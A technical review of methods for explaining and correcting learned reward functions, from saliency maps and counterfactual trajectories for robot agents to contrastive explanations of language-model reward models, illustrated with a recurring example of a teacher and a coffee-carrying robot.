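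Saliency maps can also mislead. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people tried to identify an agent's goal from an explanation, where a random guess had a 25% chance of being right. Those shown explanations from SARFA, a saliency method, consistently mistook one goal for another. A teacher misled this way would be worse off than one who knew she was guessing, because she would confidently correct something that wasn't wrong.

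### Saliency maps of the reward itself

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied saliency methods directly to the reward function, whereas the maps in the strategy game showed what affected an agent's expectations. They argue that when a trained agent behaves badly, you often can't tell from its behaviour alone whether the reward or the training was at fault. They also expect agents' behaviour to become increasingly complicated while the goals behind it stay simpler.

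In one test, an agent on a small grid earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. A neural network learned to predict this reward from pictures of the grid before and after each move. It needed the first picture to predict the reward properly, because the agent covers the block when it arrives. But the saliency map was bright almost entirely on the second picture. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 otherwise.

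They checked by editing the pictures. When they deleted the goal block, the network output nearly 1 even though the agent had reached nothing. When they put a block in each corner and the agent on one of them, the network output nearly 0. The map had suggested where to look, but they needed the edited pictures to establish what the network was doing. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reached a similar view in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* after testing claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of Atari agents. They recommend using such maps to form hypotheses, not as explanations.

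The method would suit the teacher who thinks her robot avoids laptops when it has actually learned from camera images to avoid bright objects. A saliency map that highlights the screen but not the keyboard should make her suspicious. She could then darken the screen in the image and see whether the reward changes, without staging a new scene.

The teacher might also worry about a harmless flaw. The grid network's shortcut gave quite different rewards once the grid had two goal blocks, but an agent trained on those rewards performed almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The shortcut would matter if, say, some object on the grid erased all the goal blocks, because the agent would then head for that object. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) convert a learned reward into a simpler equivalent before drawing it, and report that the simplified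 versions are often much easier to understand.

The sign also matters in gradient maps. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) includes such maps for a robot arm that works near a person's head. Under a properly learned reward, the gradient should turn negative as soon as the arm goes behind the head, and a map of absolute values would hide that change.

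### How REVEALE turns an explanation into a lesson

None of the experiments with people went on to correct the agent. REVEALE, the framework that Mahmud and colleagues presented in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* in 2023, uses the explanation itself as the thing to correct. The agent begins with pairs of trajectories, each ranked better or worse, and works out how probable each candidate reward function is. A human tester then takes it through a loop:

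1. The tester picks a state from the training data and asks the agent to explain its reward there.
2. The agent gives the reward and an attribution for each feature, according to its most probable reward function.
3. The tester accepts or rejects the explanation.
4. After a rejection, the agent shows the explanation that another candidate reward would give, and the tester picks the better of the two. A tester who can write out the correct attributions may do that instead.
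5. The agent updates its probabilities and starts again, until its explanations pass at every test state.

In their example, a self-driving car learns from data in which the driver always stops for people walking dogs, and no dog ever appears alone. The data are consistent with a reward for stopping for any pedestrian, only for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. The driver intended the car to stop for pedestrians or dogs, but the car may have learned to stop for dogs only when a person is with them.

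The tester asks about a scene with a person and dogs. The first row of the table uses attributions from the researchers' later account of the example, and the second uses invented alternatives. To keep the arithmetic simple, the last two columns treat each attribution as the reward for stopping when that feature is present.

| Explanation | Pedestrian | Dogs | Pedestrian and dogs together | Other object | Stopping for both | Stopping for dogs alone |
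|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Alternative | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

In the scene the tester asked about, both rewards favour stopping equally, so she couldn't tell them apart by watching the car there. Their explanations still differ, because the current reward gives little credit to dogs themselves. If she rejects the current reward's explanation and prefers the alternative, the agent rules out every reward function whose explanation is closer to the first row than to the second. For example, a candidate might have attributions of 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. Its cosine similarity, a measure that reaches 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional, is 0.98 with the first row and 0.78 with the second, so the agent rules it out.

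The tester needs to find 0.15 suspiciously low, even if she hasn't thought of an unaccompanied dog in advance. Someone who has only pictured dogs with owners might consider the 0.50 for the pair sensible. Seeing the alternative would help her, but this procedure shows it only after she rejects the first explanation.

For linear rewards, the mathematics looks very favourable. A single correct gradient explanation from the tester settles everything, because it is the list of true weights. But a teacher who could write that list would hardly need the agent to infer her goal, and Mahmud and colleagues accept that such feedback is hard to collect outside simple domains. Choosing between two explanations is more realistic. If the pairs are random, each choice halves the set of remaining reward functions on average, so removing x% of them takes

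k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

choices. Seven would remove about 99%. With saliency maps, even a perfect answer leaves the signs open, which for d weights means up to 2ᵈ reward functions. The teacher's three weights for the mug would leave eight.

### Results in five simulated domains

Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five small domains whose training data contained a misleading pattern:

- In WaterWorld, the water the agent should avoid always lay in the same places.
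- DogWalk is the example of the car.
- In LavaLand, the training data contained no lava.
- In AVNav, a route-planning task, roads with good mobile reception also tended to have bad accident records.
- In CoinRush, coins and enemies kept fixed colours.

The table gives the average reward in test environments that broke the pattern, when the feedback was a series of choices between two explanations. The first results column is for standard inverse reinforcement learning from the ranked trajectories, and the last is for an agent with the true reward.

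| Domain | No explanations | Gradients | Saliency | LIME | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −5.07 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 | 29.34 |

Feedback on gradients brought the agent close to the best possible result everywhere except AVNav. More trajectories could not replace this feedback. Accuracy in ranking new trajectories stopped improving after 128 training pairs for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks, because further data from the same source contained the same pattern.

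Saliency failed in DogWalk and LavaLand, which the paper attributes to the maps' use of absolute values. The feedback showed that dogs and lava mattered, but not whether they should raise or lower the reward. In DogWalk, the agent ended up far worse than with no explanations. *REVEALE*, a workshop version of the work by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, reports the same pattern there, with −13.50 for saliency and −6.10 without explanations. The missing signs did less harm in AVNav, where saliency came close to gradients and beat LIME. The problem seems simple to fix, because a map could use one colour for positive effects and another for negative ones.

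Mahmud and colleagues appear to have simulated the feedback, since they describe no human participants and average their results over 60 randomly seeded runs. Each run used 64 choices between explanations when the reward was linear and 256 when it was a neural network. Their analysis also assumes that every choice is correct. A person comparing 64 pairs of attribution lists would probably make mistakes, and Anderson's participants felt overloaded by far fewer decisions. REVEALE therefore shows that correct feedback on explanations can repair a reward function, but it does not show that people can give correct feedback.

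### Sending explanations to a critic

In their next paper, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose giving the tester's job to a critic, "whether human or an automated function". The critic would judge both the agent's behaviour and its explanation, either with a similarity score or by more abstract reasoning. Their case study is REVEALE, and they add no new experiment.

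An automated critic would spare people all those comparisons, but it needs a standard to judge by. A similarity score requires a correct explanation to compare with, so in practice somebody must already know the intended reward. A critic that reasons more abstractly might need only general knowledge, for instance that cars should stop for dogs whether or not their owners are present. It would have more trouble with one teacher's preference for keeping coffee low over the table, which only she can confirm. Future work described in the paper includes using large language models to generate explanations in natural language, which people would find easier to judge than columns of attributions.

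## Comparing two behaviours and the rewards they receive

A teacher who struggles to judge columns of attributions may still find it easy to compare two trajectories. In a contrastive explanation, the robot shows two slightly different trajectories and the reward it gives each. The teacher then looks for the difference in behaviour that explains the difference in reward.

The mug robot could show route A, past the laptop, with a reward of 0.70, and route B, around the laptop, with a reward of 0.64. As with a single run, the teacher would see that something is wrong but not which weight is causing it. A robot that gives the laptop a small weight (0.22 for upright, 0.47 for low and 0.1 for the laptop) would assign the same two rewards.

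A second pair of routes would settle the question. On route D, the mug passes as close to the laptop as on route A but as high as on route B, and it is equally upright on all three.

| Route | Low over the table | Distance from the laptop | Mug robot's score | Score with a laptop weight of 0.1 | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
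| D | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Comparing A with D shows the teacher that lifting the mug lowers the reward by 0.06. Route B lifts the mug just as high and also keeps it away from the laptop, but its reward is lower by the same 0.06, so the extra distance added no reward. The other robot would have given route D only 0.56. B and D would still receive equal rewards after rescaling.

Two pairs are enough here because only two features vary. With thirty features the teacher would need many more pairs, or a good way of choosing them.

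### Counterfactual trajectories

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) automates that choice. Each explanation pairs part of a trajectory that the agent produced with an alternative that starts in the same state but continues with different actions, and shows the average reward per state for both. In the paper's illustration, a car that drives straight gets +4 and one that swerves gets +2, which suggests that the reward function penalizes swerving or getting close to the other lane. The method works for any reward function that can score a trajectory, including a neural network.

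They could have altered single states instead, but that might produce situations that no sequence of actions leads to, and it would miss plans that take several steps. To choose among the possible alternatives, they adapt six criteria from research on explanation:

| Criterion | Which pairs score well |
|---|---|
| Validity | The two average rewards differ a lot, in either direction |
| Proximity | Each state and action in one trajectory has a close match in the other |
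| Diversity | The pair differs from earlier ones in length, starting time, and whether the alternative gets more or less reward |
| State importance | The pair starts where the agent strongly prefers some actions to others |
| Realisticness | The alternative gets a high reward compared with the original, so the agent might plausibly have done it |
| Sparsity | Both trajectories are short |

The algorithm rescales each criterion to run from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted sum. The best weights for a given user aren't known in advance, so Wehner and colleagues suggest a calibration phase that tries many random sets of weights and keeps the set that produces the most informative explanations for that user.

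The paper describes state importance as high where the agent's preferences are strong, but the formula it prints, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is highest where the agent is undecided. Maximizing the formula as printed would have the opposite of the intended effect, though this may only be a slip in the text.

To search for good pairs, Wehner and colleagues use a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to explore possible moves by random sampling. It works as follows:

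1. Start from a state in the agent's trajectory. Consider the actions that the agent has more than a 0.3% chance of taking, plus the option of stopping there.
2. Pick an action to explore, favouring those that have scored well so far and those the search has rarely tried.
3. Complete the trajectory with random actions and score the resulting pair on the six criteria.
4. Use the score to update the estimates for the actions that led to it.
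5. After ten rounds, take the action with the best estimate and repeat from the new state until the trajectory ends.

The algorithm does this from every state in the original trajectory and returns the best pair it finds.

It might not find route D for the mug robot's teacher. Validity favours comparing route A with route C, which tips the mug and loses 0.50, over comparing A with D, which loses 0.06. Realisticness and proximity favour D, so the choice depends on how much weight each criterion gets. Diversity could count against D once the teacher has seen B, because B and D may have the same length and starting time, and both get less reward than A. But D is useful because it differs from B only in its distance from the laptop. The criteria don't consider which reward functions are still consistent with the earlier pairs, whereas a method with a model of the viewer could.

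### A neural network in place of the teacher

Wehner and colleagues tested their explanations on a neural network that stood in for a human. The agent moves around a small grid that represents a burning building. The true reward is 10 for each of seven people it rescues and 1 for each step it spends using a fire extinguisher. The researchers trained an agent on this reward, recorded 1,000 demonstrations, and used inverse reinforcement learning to learn a new reward function from them. The neural network then received 800 pairs of trajectories with their rewards. Each trajectory was a list of 46 features the researchers wrote by hand, such as the number of people saved and the average distance to the extinguisher.

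It had to predict the average rewards of unseen trajectories and the differences within unseen pairs. It did best after training on pairs from the tree search. Pairs from a simpler algorithm, which deviates from the agent's trajectory for a few steps and then follows its policy again, were significantly less informative (p < 0.001), and random pairs were much worse. The better pairs took longer to find, at about 15 seconds each for the tree search, 5 for the simpler algorithm and 0.04 for random choice.

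Even so, the correlation between the stand-in's predictions and the learned rewards never exceeded 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the stand-in may have had too few examples, that the 46 features may have left out relevant information, and that the reward function was noisy, often giving different rewards in situations that looked alike.

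They also varied the weights of the six criteria. Sets of pairs chosen with a high weight on validity tended to teach the stand-in most, while the weight on sparsity hardly mattered or did harm. However, the best of the 30 sets of weights had a high weight on sparsity (0.85), so the evidence on that criterion is mixed.

These results are very weak evidence about human teachers. No teacher would study 800 pairs or be given 46 measurements of each. A network can compare all of those measurements at once, whereas a person can follow only a few, so she might benefit from short trajectories where the network didn't. She could also notice a problem from a single pair in which the agent gets more reward for leaving someone in the fire, while the network had no goal of its own and nothing to correct. The main comparison used pairs in every condition, so it tested how to choose the second trajectory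 but not whether adding one helps. Wehner and colleagues state that their experiments don't prove the explanations are informative for humans, and that they studied only one learned reward in one environment.

### Changing the scene instead of the route

Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, did test people, but with a different kind of comparison. Their explanations show behaviour on the same task in a changed scene, without any reward numbers. In their opening example, a robot that learned at the factory to fetch ceramic and metal mugs crashes when its new owner asks for a glass one. She can see that it failed, but she can't tell whether the cause was the glass, the coffee table or the position of the mug.

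The method first asks her for one demonstration of the correct behaviour. It then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would make the robot act as she did:

minimize the number of changed concepts, subject to |aₜ′ − aₜ| < ε at every step t

Here aₜ is her action, aₜ′ is the robot's action in the changed scene, and ε is the permitted difference. A concept is a visible property such as an object's colour, shape or material. If the search finds that the robot would have succeeded with a ceramic mug, the system shows her that run as a *counterfactual demonstration* and asks whether the material should matter. If she says no, the system makes copies of her demonstration with mugs of every known material and trains the robot on them.

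In a pilot study, five people tried to name the concepts relevant to a simulated robot arm's tasks without such help, and none did better than chance. Two listed too many concepts because they weren't sure what affected the robot. The other three listed too few. For example, when asked about putting an object on a blue pan, they selected the target's colour but not its shape, because they didn't imagine it could be anything but a pan.

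The main study had 20 participants, who each worked through 12 failures across three simulated domains, giving 240 responses. For each failure, they watched the robot, named the concept they thought was responsible, and said whether it should matter for their assigned goal. They then saw the counterfactual demonstration and answered again. They named the concept significantly more accurately the second time in all three domains (p < 0.001). The gain was largest for the robot arm, where the objects came in 29 shapes and 81 colours.

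Part of this gain may come from the study's design. Peng and colleagues call the study between-subject, but every participant answered first without the counterfactual and then with it, so the second answer also benefited from another look at the problem. The counterfactual also nearly gives away the answer, because it shows a scene where only the responsible concept has changed. This is less of a problem when teaching an agent than when testing participants, because a teacher wants to be told the cause.

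Participants also had to judge whether the concept mattered, because the counterfactual couldn't show this. When the assigned goal depended on the concept, as in "go to the blue object", they correctly rejected the suggested change 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, a robot that followed their feedback would have learned to ignore a concept that mattered.

Peng and colleagues then retrained the robots. The robots performed better when the feedback matched participants' accuracy after seeing the counterfactuals than when it matched their accuracy before. This goes further than a test of understanding, because it links a clearer view of the fault to a better agent. But the participants didn't provide the demonstrations, which came from a program that already had access to the correct behaviour. The retraining also used only the participants' average accuracy, choosing the right concept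 as often as they had and a random one otherwise.

The method suits a robot that responds to something it should ignore, whereas the mug robot ignores the laptop. If its teacher demonstrates route B, the search looks for a change of scene that would make the robot go round the laptop too. The robot gives the laptop no weight, so moving, closing or removing it has no effect, and the search can't identify it as the cause. The method would work better with the robot that avoids bright objects and therefore carries coffee over a closed laptop. The search could find that this robot would follow the teacher's path if the screen were lit, and the teacher could then say that the screen shouldn't matter. This requires the lit screen to be on the list of concepts, and the system must be able to edit it in the robot's camera image. Peng and colleagues tried every possible edit, which would take too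 long in a cluttered kitchen.

### When the behaviours are texts

The reward models used to train language models are a harder case. A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which developers use to train the language model to write answers people prefer. Most reward models learn from pairs of answers that people have ranked. Training treats the probability that a person prefers answer 1 as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores and σ turns any number into a probability, so only differences between scores have meaning. The model has no list of features, and the possible reasons for a high score are as varied as the texts.

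A program can edit texts more freely than robot movements, because it doesn't have to check whether an arm could make the movement. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to compare two answers and write short sentences about what the reward model might have favoured. To check each sentence, a second language model adds the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. They then train the explainer to prefer sentences that pass both checks.

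One prompt asks why cattle can fly. The proposed explanation for the difference in scores is that the higher-scoring answer responds directly before it gives context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scoring answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct reply to the end of the explanation in the higher-scoring answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

For one reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's sentences passed both checks, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without this training and 21% for an earlier method with preset attributes. About half of the trained explainer's sentences still failed, even though He and colleagues had trained it to pass this kind of test.

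A sentence can also pass for the wrong reason, because it is hard to change only one thing in a text. In another example, the editor was supposed to add a question about which type of wave the user meant. It replaced an odd question about waves on the moon with the new one, and the score rose by 2.47. The score may have risen because the new question helped or because the odd one was gone. Length is a more general problem. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), reward models often give long answers high scores however helpful they are. With such a model, a sentence like "adds supporting details" could pass both checks just because the first edit lengthens one answer and the second shortens the other. He and colleagues tell the editor to preserve length as far as possible, but it can't add details without adding words.

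Accurate explanations can still mislead a teacher. One reward model gave 4.81 to a step-by-step solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 that ended with v = 24, and 2.39 to a bare answer of v = 4. The three explanations were that the higher-scoring answer proceeds step by step, restates the equation and simplifies each step. All three passed both checks and sound like good reasons. But v is −1, so both answers are wrong, and the reward model gave the higher score to the one with the better presentation. A teacher would have to solve the equation herself to see that the explanations describe a fault in the reward model.

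He and colleagues also used the explanations to repair reward models. From 50 pairs, they identified six suspicious preferences, such as for padding, polished language and precise-sounding uncertainty. They inserted these traits into answers that people had rejected and trained the reward model to keep ranking those answers lower. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2, so the explanations accounted for only 2.5 points of the 8.5-point gain. Language models decided whether a preference was a fault, which a teacher would normally do.

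The earlier method, which uses preset attributes, comes from *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024). It edits an answer along 15 attributes, such as clarity, harmlessness and verbosity, and records whether the reward model's preference flips. An edit that flips the preference is called a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is called a semifactual. A semifactual can be just as useful for finding a gap, since it may show that the model ignores something. But Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that semifactuals cover different cases. Some may have lowered the score a great deal without quite reversing the ranking.

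Their method can distinguish models that agree for different reasons, much as route D distinguishes the two robots. In one case, two reward models both preferred an answer that withheld private information about a phone number. The first model's preference flipped when an edit made the answer less appropriate, relevant or assertive, while the second's flipped only when an edit made it less sensitive or less informative. Jiang and colleagues therefore conclude that the second model's preference has the more trustworthy basis. In another case, about betting on dog fights, the second model scored a refusal higher after an edit made the refusal disrespectful to the user.

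A fixed list of attributes can miss whatever its designers didn't think of. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) adds that edits made without using the reward model may not expose its mistakes, and uses the model's scores to guide the search for edits. This would help find faults, though a person would still have to recognize them.

None of this work reports a test of whether such comparisons help people understand or correct a reward model. Jiang and colleagues measured only how the reward models responded to edited answers, and He and colleagues used language models to write the explanations, edit the answers and judge the results. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes three annotators' votes on each example, but these provide a standard for judging reward models and don't measure what anyone learned from an explanation. The votes suggest that this standard is sometimes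 weak. Agreement was 86% for examples about vagueness and 72% for those about length, on a scale where a two-to-one split counts as 67%. This implies that annotators were unanimous on a little over half of the vagueness examples and only about one in six of the length examples. A teacher who learns that a reward model favours long answers may therefore have to decide whether she objects to that preference.

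## Saying in words which feature the agent is unsure about

A robot could estimate which features its lessons covered badly and name them in a sentence. With most of the explanations so far, the teacher has to find such gaps herself in a list, a run or a pair of routes. A list of weights, for example, doesn't show her which weights the demonstrations barely support. Merker and colleagues developed a method for naming these features in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, and tested it with people who then taught a real robot arm. Their experiment therefore covers the last two steps of the argument for explanation, better teaching and a better reward.

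### Indifference and inattention

Their model gives each feature its own β for the teacher's attention:

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + βₖwₖφₖ(ξ))

Suppose the laptop now stands in the middle of the table during the lessons. One teacher wants a laptop weight of 0.3 but is so busy keeping the mug upright that her β for the laptop is 0. Another watches the laptop closely, with a β of 10, but doesn't care about it, so her weight is 0. The laptop term, β times the weight, is 0 for both teachers. Both let the mug pass the laptop at varying distances.

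The robot can tell the two teachers apart by asking both to attend to the laptop. The first teacher's β then rises and her weight of 0.3 begins to show in her paths, while the second teacher's paths should stay as scattered as before. This is why Merker and colleagues call the request a causal intervention.

In practice the indifferent teacher may be harder to recognize, since she could take the request as a hint that she should avoid laptops. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask whether the feature matters before collecting demonstrations. In an earlier method, *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), the robot asks people about the importance of features and has them compare behaviours, then updates its estimate of the weights from both.

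### Finding the neglected feature

The robot looks for neglected features by checking how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. The distances between the mug and the laptop should cluster if the teacher is trying to keep them apart, and spread out otherwise.

The normal amount of variance differs between features, so the method needs a reference for each one. For every possible subset of features, Merker and colleagues simulate a demonstrator who attends to that subset and ignores the rest. They generate 20 demonstrations from each demonstrator, then draw 10 at random and record the variance of every feature, repeating this step 500 times. This gives each feature one distribution of variances for demonstrators who attend to it and one for those who ignore it. Both distributions are roughly chi-squared, as is usual for sample variances.

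The robot then scores every set H of features that the teacher might have neglected:

P(H | s₁², …, sₖ²) ∝ P(H) · P(s₁² | H) · P(s₂² | H) · … · P(sₖ² | H)

Here sᵢ² is the variance of feature i in the real demonstrations. The probability of sᵢ² comes from the inattentive distribution if the set H includes feature i, and from the attentive distribution if not. The robot picks the most probable H.

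As an invented example, suppose each feature of the mug task typically has a variance of 0.01 when the teacher attends to it and 0.04 when she doesn't. Her ten demonstrations have variances of 0.01 for upright, 0.01 for low over the table, and 0.03 for distance from the laptop. Under the chi-squared distribution for ten demonstrations, a variance of 0.03 is about 49 times as likely if she neglected the feature, while 0.01 is about 18 times as likely if she attended to it. If all eight possible sets of neglected features were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she neglected only the distance from the laptop is now 88%.

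The method would not have found the gap in the original lessons, though, because the laptop's distance never varied there. As the variance approaches zero, the same calculation favours attention by about 512 to 1, so the robot would conclude that the teacher had been very careful about the laptop. Simulating the references on that table wouldn't help, because the variance would be zero for both attentive and inattentive demonstrators. Merker and colleagues list objects at the edge of the workspace among the causes of gaps, but their variance test is better at finding gaps caused by inattentive teachers than gaps caused by uninformative tables. A robot could detect the second kind by checking whether the available paths differed in a feature at all.

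The formula also treats the variances as independent, though the researchers acknowledge that features are often correlated. If someone always sits at the laptop, a teacher who keeps the coffee away from that person will also keep it at a steady distance from the laptop. The robot would then count both as features the teacher attended to, and this mistake would matter when no one is sitting there.

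First, a language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. Otherwise the robot would keep asking about apples and forks, whose distances vary because nobody cares about them. Filtering also makes the search manageable, because the number of possible feature sets doubles with every feature, from 16 for four features to over a billion for thirty. The model is instructed to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and to drop it when in doubt. This is sensible for forks, but it can also remove a feature that matters to a teacher with an unusual preference. For example, if a teacher wants coffee kept away from one treasured notebook, the robot might never ask about it.

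### From the sentence to a new reward

The sentence follows a fixed template, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". The robot then asks for new demonstrations that take the named feature into account.

It chooses the weights that make the old and new demonstrations most probable together, but it assumes a different pattern of attention for each:

| | β for upright | β for low over the table | β for distance from the laptop |
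|---|---|---|---|
| Old demonstrations | High | High | Low |
| New demonstrations | Low | Low | High |

The old, scattered passes therefore no longer count as strong evidence that the laptop doesn't matter. A few careful passes can set the weight on the laptop feature, while the old demonstrations still set the other two weights. Merker and colleagues tune the high and low values on simulated teachers.

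In simulations with a robot arm and four features, a teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, and then up to five more. Whenever the teacher had neglected a single feature, the method recovered the reward faster than requests about randomly chosen features did. It was also faster for pairs of neglected features, though by an amount that depended on the pair, and it still worked when the researchers added four irrelevant objects. When the neglected feature was height over the table, however, attending to the other three features happened to produce good heights as well. The reward was therefore high from the start, and a gap of that sort is hardly worth teaching.

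The simulated teachers attended only to the feature in the request, as the learning rule assumes, so the simulation does not test whether people do this.

### Twelve people and a real arm

To find out, Merker and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a mug to the edge of a table. They told participants that the robot was bad at the task and gave them all four goals: keep the mug upright, keep it close to the table, and keep it away from electronics and from people. Every participant taught under three conditions, with the order balanced across the group:

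- With no guidance, the robot only asked for a demonstration.
- In the rollout condition, the arm first made one run on its current reward, and participants had to focus on whatever it seemed not to understand.
- In the sentence condition, the robot named the neglected feature and asked participants to focus on it.

An experimenter read the robot's lines aloud. After some practice, participants gave three demonstrations for a gap about distance from a person and three for one about distance from the laptop, for a total of 216 across the study. The researchers then measured how much the learned reward changed when they added these to the fixed set of earlier demonstrations.

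| Condition | Change in reward | Workload | Seconds per demonstration | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 17.3 | 2 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 14.6 | 5 |
| Sentence | +0.021 | 25.6 | 16.6 | 5 |

The sentence led to a better reward than either the rollout or no guidance (p < 0.001 for both), and the rollout was no better than no guidance (p = 0.966). The changes are small. The gain after a sentence is about 2% of the difference in true reward between the worst and best trajectories in the test set.

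The rollout did badly partly because some people seem to have misread it and tried to correct the wrong fault. Participants reported which features they had emphasized in each of the two tasks, giving 24 reports per condition. The chart in the published version appears to show that they left out the neglected feature in nine reports after a rollout, four with no guidance, and one after a sentence. The arm didn't choose the rollout to reveal the gap, however, so the result is evidence against showing one ordinary rollout, not against the carefully selected demonstrations of Huang or Lee and colleagues.

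Workload, time and preferences did not differ significantly. Merker and colleagues had expected the sentence to make teaching easier, but participants still had to push the same arm along a similar path. Some who preferred the rollout liked having a concrete path to correct, and one described making the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". Others preferred the sentence because they could concentrate on one thing. A participant who preferred no guidance said that knowing exactly what the robot was unsure about made them think harder about how to correct it.

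### How much the weighting contributes

The rewards in the table come from two different learning rules. The researchers pooled old and new demonstrations in the ordinary way for the first two conditions. They used the special weighting for the sentence condition, reasoning that only the sentence gives the robot grounds to assume what the teacher was attending to.

When Merker and colleagues pooled the sentence demonstrations in the ordinary way too, the reward changed by −0.017, almost the same change as in the other conditions. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183), although the sentence condition still did slightly better. Most of the sentence's measured advantage therefore seems to come from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations, and there is little sign that the demonstrations themselves were better.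 With only 12 people, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

The sentence still has a use, because the weighting depends on an assumption about the teacher's attention that isn't justified if the robot says nothing. But half of the weighting, discounting old demonstrations, doesn't need that assumption. If the distances to the laptop are suspiciously scattered, the robot can discount its old demonstrations on that feature without telling anyone. The study compared full weighting with none, so it can't separate the effect of discounting old demonstrations from the effect of trusting new ones.

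After the robot's sentence, people's demonstrations varied more on the features it hadn't named, which suggests that they were less careful about those. On the named feature, the average scores barely changed. Distance from the laptop scored 0.380 after a sentence, 0.378 with no guidance and 0.360 after a rollout, where higher means further away. Distance from the person scored 0.418, 0.412 and 0.393, in the same order.

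Participants disagreed about what the sentence meant, which these averages don't show. Some took uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" as a request to keep as far away as possible. Others thought the robot needed to see a safe working distance, and brought the mug closer than they had without guidance. In the task about the person, the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.022 with no guidance to 0.099 after a sentence. Merker and colleagues suggest pairing the feature's name with a picture of the intended behaviour. A more specific question, such as how close the mug may come to the laptop, might also help.

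The instructions probably narrowed the gap between conditions. Participants heard all four goals again before each condition, so even without guidance most of them attended to the neglected feature. A teacher at home gets no such reminder, so the sentence might help her more. But the participants already knew the robot's features and agreed that each one mattered, so the study gives little evidence about teachers who find the named feature puzzling or don't care about it. Participants were also correcting neglect in someone else's demonstrations, which may be easier than correcting it in their own.

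### The same sentence before a question

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues have the robot say which feature it is unsure about before it asks the teacher to choose between two trajectories. They also use the diagnosis to correct the robot's starting beliefs. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, treats the weights of neglected ones as unknown, and assumes the weights of irrelevant ones are near zero. It then picks the pairs of trajectories whose comparison should most reduce its remaining uncertainty.

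The first study had combined the sentence with the corrected beliefs. Another 12 people answered ten questions for each of two gaps with neither, with each alone, and with both. The sentence alone improved the learned reward (p = 0.001), the corrected beliefs alone improved it by a similar amount (p = 0.003), and the two together improved it most.

The sentence may still not cause all of the effect that the study design attributes to it. In the method as described, the robot that gives a sentence also assumes that the person's answers depend only on the named feature, which changes how it interprets them and which questions it asks next. To isolate the sentence's effect on people, the researchers would have to give it to half the participants while the robot interpreted everyone's answers in the same way.

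This time the sentence did reduce workload, which averaged 17.6 with the sentence alone and 17.2 with both, compared with 24.7 with neither. Participants also rated the questions as easier and said they understood their purpose better. They had no arm to push, so a cue about where to look helped with a larger part of the task. Even so, their rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others.

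That doubt is about a real weakness, which also appears in the simulations. When one feature was neglected and the simulated teacher based its answers on that feature alone, the learned reward improved quickly and then got worse. If the teacher always prefers the route farther from the laptop, her answers keep increasing the laptop's weight. The method limits the overall size of the weights, so the others shrink.

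Suppose the mug robot learns weights of 0.4 for keeping the mug upright, 0.15 for staying low and 0.85 for distance from the laptop. A new route, E, lifts the mug so high that it scores only 0.3 for staying low, but 1.0 for distance from the laptop. The robot values E at 1.295 and route B at 1.27, so it takes E. The teacher values E at 0.86 and B at 0.91. The robot learned from her answers that the laptop matters, but not how much extra height she would accept for more distance from it. Merker and colleagues propose widening the teacher's attention as the gap closes, but leave open when to do this.

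### When the sentence names the wrong feature

In both studies with people, the sentence naming the uncertain feature was always correct. A robot at home would have to rely on its own diagnosis, and the weighting makes a mistake harmful.

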